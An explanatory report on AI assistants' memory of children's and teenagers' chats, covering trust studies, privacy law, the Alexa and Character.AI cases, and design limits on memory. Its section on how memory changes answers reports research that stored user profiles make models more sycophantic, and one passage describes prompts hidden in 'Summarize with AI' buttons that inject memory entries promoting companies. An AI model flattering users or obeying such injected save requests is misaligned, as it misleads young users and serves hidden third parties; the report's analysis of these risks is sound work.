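The opposite worry is that a teenager who reads "people who work for OpenAI can sometimes read your chats" will close the app without asking for help she needs. Some people do hold back when they believe they are known or overheard. The 16-year-old in Shanghai kept quiet about herself for this reason, though her fear came from videos about robots defeating humans, not from a privacy notice. One of the American adults was less willing to tell ChatGPT deeply personal things because he assumed someone might read them.

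But people can worry about storage and still confide in an assistant. Another participant in Cao and colleagues' study named privacy as his biggest concern before anyone had mentioned it, and also described turning to ChatGPT for encouragement after hard days at work. Most participants did nothing to protect their privacy. In the 2020 robot experiment, trust remained well above the middle of the scale after all 14 explanations.

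These averages may hide a few people who react strongly. In that experiment, the standard deviation of trust was 0.94 among children who heard what the robot lacked and 0.53 among the others. The explanations may have sharply reduced trust in a few children while barely changing it in many. Part of the difference must come from the scale, since the other group's scores were bunched near the top, but a notice about memory could easily have a similarly uneven effect. If it deterred only one teenager in 50 from asking, the average would barely change, even though that teenager might have the most serious reason to ask.

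Qiu and colleagues' survey hints that socially anxious older teenagers might be the most easily deterred. Among students older than about 16 and a half, those with more social anxiety trusted chatbots less. This finding comes from a follow-up analysis done after the researchers' main prediction about anxiety had failed, so it needs repeating. If it holds, a company should check how anxious older teenagers respond to a notice, as well as how the average user does.

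Frank disclosure can also remove a fear. A teenager who believes that her mother can read everything she types may avoid asking about self-harm. An accurate notice for a linked ChatGPT account would tell her that her mother can't read her chats but may get a safety alert. The first fact might encourage her to ask, but the second might stop her, and only a trial could show which effect is stronger. Leaving out the alert would probably get more teenagers to confide in the assistant, but some of them would later discover that it was less discreet than it had seemed.

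### Calibrated trust or just less trust

Qiu and colleagues recommend that future studies separate calibrated trust from trusting too much or too little. To do this for privacy, a researcher needs both true and false statements about the assistant. For ChatGPT, "If I delete a chat, it disappears from my chat list" is true, while *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* showed that "ChatGPT saves only what I ask it to" is false. Teenagers would see either a notice or nothing, then rate their confidence in each statement from 1 to 5.

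The results in this table are invented.

| Possible result | Confidence in true statements | Confidence in false statements | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Notice calibrates trust | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Notice only lowers trust | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Notice reassures too much | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A notice that makes children's trust more accurate can produce the same average trust as one that only lowers it, so a single trust score, like those in the robot experiments and the Shanghai survey, can't distinguish the two. A successful notice widens the gap between children's confidence in true statements and their confidence in false ones, whether average trust rises or falls. For example, a teenager who starts out convinced that the company keeps everything forever should end up trusting deletion somewhat more.

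The researcher should also check whether the retention notice affects trust in unrelated areas, such as math. Each teenager could judge a few of the assistant's answers to math problems, some right and some wrong. The notice contains no information about math, so if teenagers who read it reject more of the correct answers than those who didn't, their trust in the assistant's math has become less accurate. Teenagers' views of the company's motives are harder to score, because no published rule establishes how much a company cares about its users. But they can still be right or wrong about specific practices, such as whether the company trains models on their chats by default.

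Teenagers should rate the same statements again after a month of using the assistant, when it may have started to feel like a friend. At the first rating, a teenager may know that a chatbot can save things without being asked, but she hasn't yet spent a month with one that remembers her exams, her friends and her bad days.

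## What the law requires on notice and retention

Whether a company has to explain an assistant's memory to a 12-year-old depends mostly on where she lives. In the United States, federal law requires some companies to inform her parents. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the company has to inform her as well, in words she can understand. The American rule no longer covers her at 14, but the European and British rules still do.

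### A notice written for parents

The American rule implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, published amendments in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of them. The rule covers online services directed to children under 13 and any other online service whose operator actually knows that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

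A general-purpose assistant can therefore have many young users and few duties under COPPA. If a 12-year-old registers as a 19-year-old, the company may never learn her age. It is less clear whether COPPA applies if she later mentions in a chat that she is 12. The assistant might even save her age as a memory without any employee having read it.

Personal information under the rule includes anything about a child that the operator collects from her online and combines with an identifier. A saved memory about a girl's panic attacks, attached to her account, fits this definition. Inferred data fit it less clearly, because a company that guesses her family's income arguably hasn't collected that guess from her.

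Before collecting a child's information, the operator must send a notice directly to a parent and get verifiable consent. The notice must set out what information the operator wants, how the operator will use it and who else might receive it. The parent can let the child use the service but refuse to let the operator disclose the information to others, unless the disclosure is integral to the service.

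The direct notice doesn't have to include how long the company keeps the data, only a link to a longer online notice that contains the retention policy. A parent can therefore give valid consent without seeing a deletion date. Few parents are likely to follow the link, given how quickly those in the KidsZone experiment skimmed a policy already in front of them.

The company must also link to the online notice close to wherever it asks children for information, which for a chatbot presumably means the chat screen. A child could tap the link, but the rule requires notices only for parents, even though the Federal Trade Commission wrote that publishing retention policies could inform "parents' and children's choices."

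The rule waives prior consent for a voice recording if the company collects nothing else, uses the recording only to answer the child's request and then deletes it immediately. A company whose assistant stored what the child said for later conversations couldn't rely on this exception.

### A deletion date for children's data

A company covered by COPPA must have a specific purpose for collecting a child's personal information, and may keep the information only while it reasonably needs it for that purpose. The current text, in eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, adds that this information "may not be retained indefinitely." The company must have a written policy that states why it collects the information, its business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it.

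During the FTC's consultation, the advertising trade group IAB asked whether a company could keep children's data to personalize content. The FTC answered that it could, provided its online notice stated that purpose, the business need and a timeframe for deletion. For persistent memory, this is probably the most useful passage in the American rules, because it means that "personalization" alone doesn't justify keeping a child's remarks forever. KidsZone's promise to keep data "only as long as necessary" would fall short, since it gives no timeframe. ChatGPT's ordinary chats have no expiry date, which would also fall short if OpenAI applied the same policy to a child covered by COPPA.

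Several companies and trade groups asked for exceptions. The game developer Epic Games, for example, wanted to keep players' scores and communications indefinitely, in line with what users expect. The FTC refused, but it allowed companies with a business need to count the retention period from the child's last use of the service. The rule still requires a deletion date, but if a 7-year-old talks to an assistant every week until she is 12, the retention period might not begin until she stops.

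The FTC's commentary also requires consent for using children's data to train AI, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025).

### What changes at 13

COPPA's notice, consent and retention rules don't apply to information a company collects from anyone 13 or older, so American teenagers have no equivalent federal right to a retention notice or a deletion date.

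Federal law protects consumers of any age from unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells a 15-year-old that it has erased her chats but keeps them, the FTC can act. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. But this law doesn't list what a company must tell her about memory, so the FTC usually has to show that a particular statement or omission misled people.

Some states go further. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, covers users under 18 if the service is primarily directed to minors or the operator actually knows the user is a minor. The operator may process the personal data of a user aged 13 to 17 only if this is strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as providing a service the teenager requested, or if she gives informed consent herself. A chatbot can answer a math question without remembering last month's conversation,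 so there is a good argument that the operator should ask her before turning on memory. The operator could reply that memory is part of the service she requested.

### The Alexa case

The clearest American precedent for an assistant that stores what children say is a case about Amazon's Alexa. The U.S. Department of Justice made its allegations in *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon settled without admitting or denying them.

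More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. When a child spoke to Alexa, Amazon saved a recording and a transcript, and by default it kept both indefinitely, even if the child stopped using the profile. Alexa also had an early form of saved memory, a feature called "Remember This" (later renamed "Notes"), through which Amazon stored things that children told Alexa to remember.

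Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's Alexa recordings: to respond to children, to let parents review what their children had said, and to improve speech recognition. The government replied that Alexa needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping it forever. The same reasoning could apply to an assistant's memory. A company might have a good reason to remember that a child is studying fractions this term, but not to keep that information until she leaves school.

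Amazon told parents that they could delete their children's recordings at any time. According to the complaint, until mid-2019 it deleted the audio but kept the transcripts and used them to improve its products. When a user chose "delete recording," both the play button and the written text disappeared from the screen, so a parent who checked would have seen no sign that Amazon still had the transcript. For about a year, 30,000 employees could also access users' recordings, and about half of them had no business need for that access.

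Amazon defended keeping recordings until parents deleted them, saying this gave parents insight into their children's use of Alexa and helped the company improve its services. Some parents may well value an old recording of their child's voice, and the settlement allowed them to ask Amazon to keep one.

The company paid a $25 million civil penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The proposed text of the settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), also required Amazon to:

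- find child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months and delete the child's information within another 90 days, unless a parent asked to keep it or the child started using the profile again
- delete a child's information when a parent requested it
- stop using deleted information to create or improve products
- publish an explanation of why it keeps voice data and how users and parents can have them deleted

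The order's deletion requirement still applied to children who turned 13 during the 18 months. But the order allowed Amazon to keep using any model or other product it had built before deleting the data. It also didn't require Amazon to say in its published explanation how long it keeps recordings. Amazon could put that explanation in an FAQ, where an 8-year-old is unlikely to find it.

OpenAI discloses on its help pages that a saved memory can remain after a chat is deleted, whereas Amazon allegedly hid the transcripts it kept. But if a parent asked a company covered by COPPA to delete everything, just disclosing that some of it would remain wouldn't satisfy the request. In its advice on the Amazon case, the Federal Trade Commission told businesses to also look for copies in backups, separate databases and other locations.

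### Telling the child herself

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's very similar version give people of any age rights over the data companies hold about them. Article 13 requires a company that collects data from someone to tell them what it will use the data for and how long it will store it, or the criteria that determine the storage period if it can't give one. Article 12 requires plain language, "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child."

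The EU's official guidelines on transparency interpret these duties to mean that a user must be able to work out from the notice how long the company will keep particular data in her own case. A promise to keep data as long as necessary for legitimate purposes isn't enough. The company should also give different periods for different kinds of data where relevant, which for an assistant would mean separate periods for chats, saved memories and safety records. "Until you delete it" is a usable answer for a chat, but OpenAI's "for a limited time," which applies to safety summaries, is harder to defend.

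Regulators have enforced the language requirement. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined TikTok €750,000 for giving Dutch users, many of them young children, a privacy statement only in English. In 2025, Italy's authority fined the developer of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly for its inadequate privacy policy.

A teenager who regrets what she typed also has a right to have it erased. The GDPR gives this right to everyone and specifically applies it to data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent. The user can still exercise the right as an adult, so a 20-year-old could ask a company to erase what she told its assistant at 13. Personal data under the GDPR includes information the company inferred about her, so her request would cover a memory such as "has low self-esteem" even if she never used those words.

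The right to erasure has limits. A company can keep data it needs for a legal obligation or legal claim. If the company relied on a contract or its own legitimate interests instead of consent, she would need a different ground for erasure, such as the company no longer needing the data. She also has to remember that the data might exist, which may be hard seven years later.

### Why a parent's consent isn't enough

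When a company relies on consent to process a child's data for an online service, the GDPR requires a parent's permission if the child is under 16. EU countries can set a lower age, down to 13, and the UK has chosen 13. So a British 12-year-old may need a parent's permission to use an assistant.

A parent's permission makes the processing lawful, but the right to information belongs to the child, because the data are about her. Nothing in the GDPR transfers that right to a parent. The EU guidelines state explicitly that a child keeps her right to transparency when a parent has consented, for as long as she deals with the company. The company should therefore explain the assistant's memory to both parent and child, probably in different words.

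This rule also makes practical sense, because a parent gives permission once, while the child decides every day what to type. A child who wants to ask about something happening at home may need the information to work out who could find out, including her parents.

### Memory and the UK Children's Code

The UK adds more specific standards in its Children's Code, a statutory code from the ICO. It applies to most online services that people under 18 are likely to use, whether or not the company designed them for children. Breaking a standard isn't automatically illegal, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account.

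Three of its standards bear directly on memory:

| Standard | What the code asks for | What it could mean for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Prominent information suited to the child's age, with short explanations when a use of data begins | A notice when memory is turned on, as well as a privacy policy |
| Default settings | High privacy unless the company can show a compelling reason, considering the child's best interests | Memory off until the child chooses it |
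| Data minimization | Only the data needed for the parts of a service in which the child is "actively and knowingly engaged" | A separate choice about memory, and no saved details that the assistant doesn't need |

The words "actively and knowingly" make it hard to justify turning on memory without explaining it. A 14-year-old who believes each new chat starts from nothing isn't knowingly using a memory feature, however much it improves her answers. A company could still argue for exceptions. For example, it might have a compelling reason to carry over a recent warning sign of suicide, but that reason wouldn't cover her favorite bands.

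Under the code, companies that offer parental controls should also explain them to the child in a way suited to her age. For example, she should know if a parent can turn off her assistant's memory or receive a safety alert about her. The ICO's separate design advice suggests ways to explain these controls, but the duty to do so comes from the code and the law behind it.

### New laws on chatbots

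In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers began to regulate chatbots directly, mainly after reports of minors becoming attached to companion chatbots or discussing suicide with them. Most of these measures require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but few require companies to disclose what the machine will remember.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines a companion partly as a system that retains information from earlier sessions and uses it to personalize the relationship. The law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, but the notice has to state only that the user isn't communicating with a human. A company could therefore meet the notice requirement without mentioning the memory feature that helps bring it under the law.

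California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, which suggests memory. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. The law doesn't require the operator to explain how the chatbot sustains the relationship.

| Measure | Who it protects | What the user must learn | Memory or stored chats |
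|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | All ages | That the companion is not human | In the definition only |
| California SB 243 | All ages, with extra duties for known minors | That the chatbot is AI; for minors, also to take breaks | Implied by the definition |
| Utah HB 452 (mental-health chatbots) | All ages | That the chatbot is AI | Limits on selling or sharing what users type |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | All ages | That the system is AI, unless this is obvious | None |
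| China's draft rules of December 2025 | All ages, with extra duties for minors | That the system is AI | Deletion of chat history; consent before training |

The duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It doesn't mention memory, but that omission matters less in Europe than in the United States because European users still have their rights under the GDPR. China's draft on chatbots that imitate human personalities is the main exception in the table. It proposed that users could delete their chat histories and that guardians could have a minor's history deleted.

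American regulators have asked companies about stored conversations even where the law doesn't require a notice. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots and young users, such as how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement, but the companies send their answers to the FTC rather than to young users.

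Telling children that a chatbot is a machine may do little to correct their ideas about its memory. The children in the Scottish study rarely mistook Alexa for a human, so reminding them every three hours that it was a machine would have repeated what they already knew without explaining who could review their words.

### When a company sells the chats

Retention also determines what a company can hand to someone else. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company would seek to sell all or nearly all of its assets free of earlier claims on them, which bankruptcy law can allow.

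Within days, a coalition of 40 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). On November 16, Smirks and Pangs signed an agreement to buy the platform for $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order moving users' chats without asking for their consent again. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer, which had existed for only a day before it bid.

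A week later, 42 attorneys general filed an objection. The chat histories came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The company had linked the chats to profiles, IP addresses and, for users it had flagged, risk scores.

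The attorneys general objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data when users asked (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). The buyer could also sell the data again. Character.AI had told users that it would not sell their personal information. A teenager could have read and fully understood the company's retention disclosure and still been wrong about who would hold her chats in 2027.

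On December 2, the day after the auction, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the sale will not transfer any accounts of users under 18 "or their associated data." Adults' accounts and chat histories will transfer so that adults can keep using the service. The company disputes that this amounts to selling data to a data buyer, because the new owner plans to run the platform. The court still has to approve the sale, and hearings are scheduled for December 7 and 8.

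The exclusion protects only the minors Character.AI knows are minors. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult could have her chats transferred with everyone else's. The announcement also doesn't say whether the exclusion covers chats that a user who is now 19 had at 16, and it doesn't commit the company to deleting the data it excludes from the transfer.

Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). A year later, it still had chat histories from minors' accounts that it could offer for sale. If it had deleted those conversations when it ended the feature for minors, the attorneys general would have had far less to object to on the minors' behalf.

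## Ways to limit memory for young users

Limits on memory protect teenagers who never read a notice or who misunderstand it, because a company can't sell, leak or misuse a conversation it no longer has. But every limit also takes away something useful, so it helps to ask which harms a teenager could avoid herself if she understood the product.

A 14-year-old who knows that her assistant remembers past conversations can decide not to tell it about her brother's arrest. She can do much less about how memory changes the answers she gets, because she doesn't see the answers she would have gotten without it.

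### How memory changes the answers

Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether information about the user makes this worse. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to check, and counted how often 14 models endorsed a claim they should have corrected or questioned. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised that rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

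This also seems to happen with real users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people and found that agreement increased most when models had a memory profile of the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that systems which extract memories from past chats are more sycophantic than models that reread the chats, and that the extraction step accounts for a substantial part of the increase. This may be because a short note drops the doubts and context around the original remark.

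Suppose a girl's saved memories include "feels that her math teacher is unfair to her." She asks whether a low grade was justified, and the assistant says it wasn't. Without that memory, it would have told her to check her working again, but she has no way of knowing this.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report far higher failure rates in *PersistBench*. Half of the 18 models they tested gave in to the user's stored beliefs in at least about 98% of the relevant tests. These rates don't estimate failure in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three replies went wrong. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, which is more informative than the rates themselves.

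None of these researchers set out to study minors. The remedy could be a better model instead of less memory, since in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus. Still, a teenager can't tell which kind of model she is talking to, even if she knows that it remembers her.

### Off by default, or saved only on request

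The simplest limit is to leave memory off until the teenager turns it on, the reverse of ChatGPT's usual default. This protects teenagers who never open the settings. It fails if a prompt offers "better answers" and a teenager taps yes just to dismiss it, as 8-year-old Theo did with the consent button in his referee game. With only one switch, she also can't let the assistant remember her algebra work without letting it remember what she says about her family.

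If the assistant saves things only on request, a child can choose what it saves, one item at a time. This rule would have kept out nearly all the entries in the two audits of adults' ChatGPT memories. But other people can forge these requests. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), Microsoft researchers found more than 50 prompts that companies had hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources or to recommend their products first. A student who clicked such a button could save an advertisement without seeing it. Children should therefore make save requests by tapping a control outside the conversation, because any text that reaches the model can contain a forged request.

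A stricter version covers the chats themselves. *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (Sehgal, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a mental-health chatbot keep nothing by default. It would ask "Save this conversation?" at the end of a conversation. A user who said yes could change her mind later, download a copy to her own device, or put the saved chats behind a passcode.

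All 14 people they interviewed wanted the chatbot to keep some history, but this is compatible with the recommendation because they didn't necessarily want it to keep every conversation. One participant suggested that the chatbot ask permission before saving. Another was uneasy about how much it would know but found it "more convenient to just build on things I've said." In the researchers' survey of 362 people aged 12 to 23, 69% wanted personalized recommendations from a chatbot, while 68% were worried about privacy.

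Sehgal and colleagues haven't tested the save button. A user in distress might close the app without tapping anything and lose the advice she wanted to reread. A company could reduce this risk by holding an unsaved chat for a day before deleting it. The interviews are also weak evidence about minors, since the participants were aged 14 to 20 and only one was under 18.

### Expiry, and a reset at 18

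Automatic expiry gives each memory a deletion date, so an assistant doesn't remember a teenager's bad week in ninth grade for years. The period could depend on the content. An assistant might remember an exam date until the exam and a quarrel for a week, but a nut allergy until the user deletes it.

A promise to delete memories after a set time is hard to keep. If the system restarts the countdown whenever it uses a memory, it may never delete the ones it uses most. An old remark could also survive in a newer sentence when ChatGPT rewrites its notes, or ChatGPT could retrieve it from the original chat. The deletion date therefore has to apply to the original chat and everything the system derived from it. Somebody also has to check that the deletion worked. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, found assistants sometimes brought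 back memories that users had deleted.

A reset at 18 would clear everything on one date. ChatGPT doesn't appear to do this. The company could then no longer use something a girl confided at 13 to help choose the ads she sees at 18, but the reset wouldn't protect her in the five years before. It could also delete her notes on college applications just when she needs them. The company should let her download her data and choose what to keep. If she ignores the offer, deletion is the better default, because she has probably forgotten much of what is there.

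### One subject at a time

An assistant can also keep a separate memory for each subject or project. In a math project, it can use earlier chats from that project but no memories from elsewhere, and it can't use the math chats outside the project.

This prevents what Pulipaka and colleagues call cross-domain leakage, when a memory from one part of life distorts an answer about another. In their tests, which again used cases chosen to be difficult, the failure rate was highest when memories of education and formative experiences affected answers about health, at 61% on a cautious estimate.

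Keeping memory separate by subject may also reduce flattery. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a long run of unrelated math, science and coding questions slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, while personal conversation raised it. The questions weren't a record of one student's mistakes, so the result doesn't apply exactly, but it suggests that a tutor's memory of a student's algebra is less of a problem than an assistant's memory of her opinions and feelings.

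Separating memory by project has a weakness because teenagers don't sort their thoughts that way. A girl working on equations may ask about something that has been worrying her all day, and the math project's memory will then contain it.

### Topics and guesses to leave out

Companies already exclude some topics, as Claude does with health by default. The hard part is deciding what belongs on the list.

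Xu and colleagues asked 146 American adults what they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. They derived 15 categories from 179 incidents. Some match the types of sensitive data that laws list, but others, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences and stigmatized activities, often don't. A teenager's list would probably be different again, and might include a crush, a failed test or what she said about her mother, none of which a lawyer is likely to consider sensitive.

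The researchers then built FENCE, a filter between a conversation and the assistant's memory. The user picks categories once. When a later conversation touches on one of them, the assistant can still use the information in its replies, but nothing from that conversation enters memory unless the user makes an exception. Unlike a temporary chat, FENCE works even if the user doesn't think of it before typing. Fifteen adults tried both FENCE and ordinary memory settings, and described FENCE as easier to use, easier to understand and more trustworthy.

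A filter that keeps sensitive topics out of memory will make mistakes. One that blocks sexuality might discard a biology lesson on reproduction, and one that blocks health might discard a mention of an allergy. A child's own list of blocked topics can also reveal private information. If a boy has blocked only "sexuality," anyone who opens his settings learns that the subject matters to him. Excluding the same topics for all minors would avoid this privacy problem.

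A rule against storing inferences would let the assistant keep "has a test on Friday" but not "has low self-esteem." This would keep conclusions that a teenager never stated, and may not know about, out of the assistant's memory. Facts and inferences are hard to separate, since even a summary involves some interpretation. And if the chats remain available, the model can draw the same conclusion again each time it answers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* proposes a tool called Attribution Shield, which predicts what the system might infer from a message, warns the user and suggests a safer wording. However, a 13-year-old would then have another warning to read before getting her answer.

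### One month under four policies

Suppose a 15-year-old does her homework in an assistant's math project and uses ordinary chats for everything else. In March she has four conversations:

- **March 3:** She keeps losing minus signs in quadratic equations and asks the assistant to remember this.
- **March 5:** She writes that she will never speak to her friend Maya again. They make up that weekend.
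- **March 20:** In the middle of some equations, she asks why her heart races at night.
- **March 26:** She jokes that she is leaving school to become a pirate and wants a resignation letter for the principal.

The table lists what the assistant could still use in a new math chat on April 1, assuming it would normally save something from each conversation and would take the joke literally.

| | Saved only on request | Deleted after 14 days | Math project only | Health excluded |
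|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | The note about minus signs | The March 20 equations only | Both homework sessions | The March 3 session only |
| Quarrel | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | "Has fallen out with Maya" |
| Health worry | Nothing | "Heart races at night" | "Heart races at night" | Nothing |
| Joke | Nothing | "Plans to leave school" | Nothing | "Plans to leave school" |

Saving on request gives the best result here, but only because she asked for something useful. On March 5 she could easily have told the assistant to remember that she hated Maya. The 14-day limit deletes the most helpful note of the month and keeps the joke. The health filter, which works like FENCE, blocks the whole March 20 conversation, including a homework session, and does nothing about the quarrel.

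A ban on stored inferences wouldn't have caught the joke, because she did say she was leaving school. Combining the math project with the health filter would leave only the March 3 session, which is probably enough for a tutor. Under any of the four policies, the company would still have all four transcripts unless it also deleted the chats.

### What a limit takes away

A tutor that remembers a child's trouble with minus signs can start there next time instead of having to find the problem again. Memory also saves a teenager from repeatedly explaining that she has dyslexia or lives with her grandmother. Direct evidence that an assistant's memory helps children learn is hard to find, but Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often models missed a memory that would have improved an answer.

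The researchers tried two ways of filtering memories before the model saw them. One passed on only memories very close in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, failures from leakage fell from 50% to none and failures from sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the model failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%, so the strictest setting was almost the same as having no memory.

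In the other, a second language model picked out the relevant memories. Leakage fell to 31%, and failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a user's opinion is often relevant to her question. A relevance filter will let through the memory "feels that her math teacher is unfair" when she asks about her math grade. To prevent this, a company would have to leave such opinions out of memory or train its models to disagree with them when necessary.

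### Alerts that came only after weeks

Memory can also help detect danger that builds up gradually. A request for help with a goodbye letter may look harmless on its own but worrying alongside what the user wrote the week before.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents in the summer of 2026. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no alerts arrived. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

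If that is right, deleting a teenager's history could delay or prevent an alert. But the older accounts differed from the new ones in more than their history of sensitive topics. OpenAI's systems might treat any account cautiously in its first days, or ignore a burst of alarming messages from a new account because it looks like a test. The finding also doesn't show that the alerts relied on the memory ChatGPT uses for personalization, since they could have come from chat logs or separate safety records.

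An experiment could help show whether turning off memory affects the alerts parents receive when a child is in crisis. Testers could open accounts linked to a parent's on the same day, fill half with weeks of sensitive conversations and half with harmless ones, and switch memory off in half of each group. They would then send the same crisis message from every account. If alerts were equally common with memory on and off, parents could turn it off without losing them.

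The finding is also a poor argument for retaining more of young users' data. A system that needs weeks of history to detect risk will miss a teenager who describes a suicide plan on her first day, when it could have responded to what she wrote. According to the institute's full report, ChatGPT sends no parental alerts for teenagers without a linked parent, however much it remembers.

Even where history matters, a company can store warning signs, such as a recent mention of self-harm, without storing a girl's friends, her favorite bands and her views on her teacher. OpenAI already does this with its safety summaries. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

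A company should set a deletion date for these records, use them only for safety, and tell users that they exist. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about self-harm could make the assistant needlessly guarded with a teenager who can't see or correct the note.

### How much a parent should see

Parents may want to read whatever an assistant keeps about their child. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, showed invented exchanges between children and chatbots to 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. Twenty wanted an alert when something worrying came up, 13 wanted full transcripts, and eight wanted summaries, with some asking for more than one of these. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often, and some expected to monitor their children less as they grew up. Others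 thought that constant access might be intrusive but necessary.

Parents' worries are reasonable, and a parent of a 7-year-old may need to see almost everything. But a teenager may be asking about her sexuality, her parents' divorce or violence at home, and the parent who reads the transcript may be the person she is afraid of. One participant in the Indian study avoided official mental-health support so that there would be no record of it, knowing their parents would disapprove. A teenager who expects her parents to read her chats could avoid an assistant for the same reason.

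Memory makes this conflict worse because a parent who picks up an unlocked phone could read a one-page memory summary in a minute, while reading the months of chats behind it would take hours. ChatGPT's rule that linked parents can't read chats doesn't prevent this, but a passcode on the memory settings would.

Driscoll and colleagues propose that children should have privacy by default, and that a parent who wants more access should state a purpose and a time limit. In their example, the chatbot alerts a parent to something worrying, and the parent talks to the child. If the parent still needs to see more, the child is told, and access returns to the minimum once the problem is over. This seems a sensible compromise, but the researchers interviewed no children, and children might object even to the alerts.

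The memory switch, which only the parent controls on a linked ChatGPT account, could follow a similar compromise. A company could let either the parent or the teenager turn memory off, but require both to agree before turning it on. A parent could then prevent an assistant from building a profile, but couldn't force one on a 16-year-old who didn't want it.

### Knowing who is a minor

A company can apply special limits to minors only if it knows which users are minors, and many children give false ages. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether chatbots could tell from a conversation that a user was a child. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. In 720 of them, the software posed as a child of 5, 7, 9 or 11. Some messages stated the child's age or school grade, while others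 only hinted at it through homework, games or television shows. After each message, the software asked the chatbot to guess the user's age.

When a message stated the user's age or grade, at least 93% of the chatbots' age guesses were under 13. After a single hint, only 19% were. After six hints in the same chat, 42% were, but only one in 15 for the 11-year-old. None of the chatbots blocked a user they had identified as under 13, although four of the five companies' policies exclude such children and Google's requires a parent's consent.

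The researchers ran the tests without logging in, so they couldn't observe account-based age checks. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's adult-registered accounts never switched to the teen version either. The missing step doesn't seem technically difficult. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 3 model to watch for signs of a child and end the chat once it was confident it was talking to one, it did so in 59 of 60 experiments in which a single message stated the age or grade.

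Age estimation also conflicts with the aim of storing less. Guesses improved as the chat went on, so a company could claim that it needs a teenager's conversations to protect her. The company would only need to store the conclusion, "probably under 18," and could delete the conversations behind it. Storing that estimate would be an exception to any ban on stored inferences, and users whose age the system got wrong would need a way to correct it.

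Some minors will still avoid these limits. Consumer Reports notes that a child can avoid ChatGPT's parental controls by opening another account with a different email address or by using ChatGPT without logging in. A logged-out chat has no profile to store memories in, but a second account registered to an adult has all the memory features adults get.

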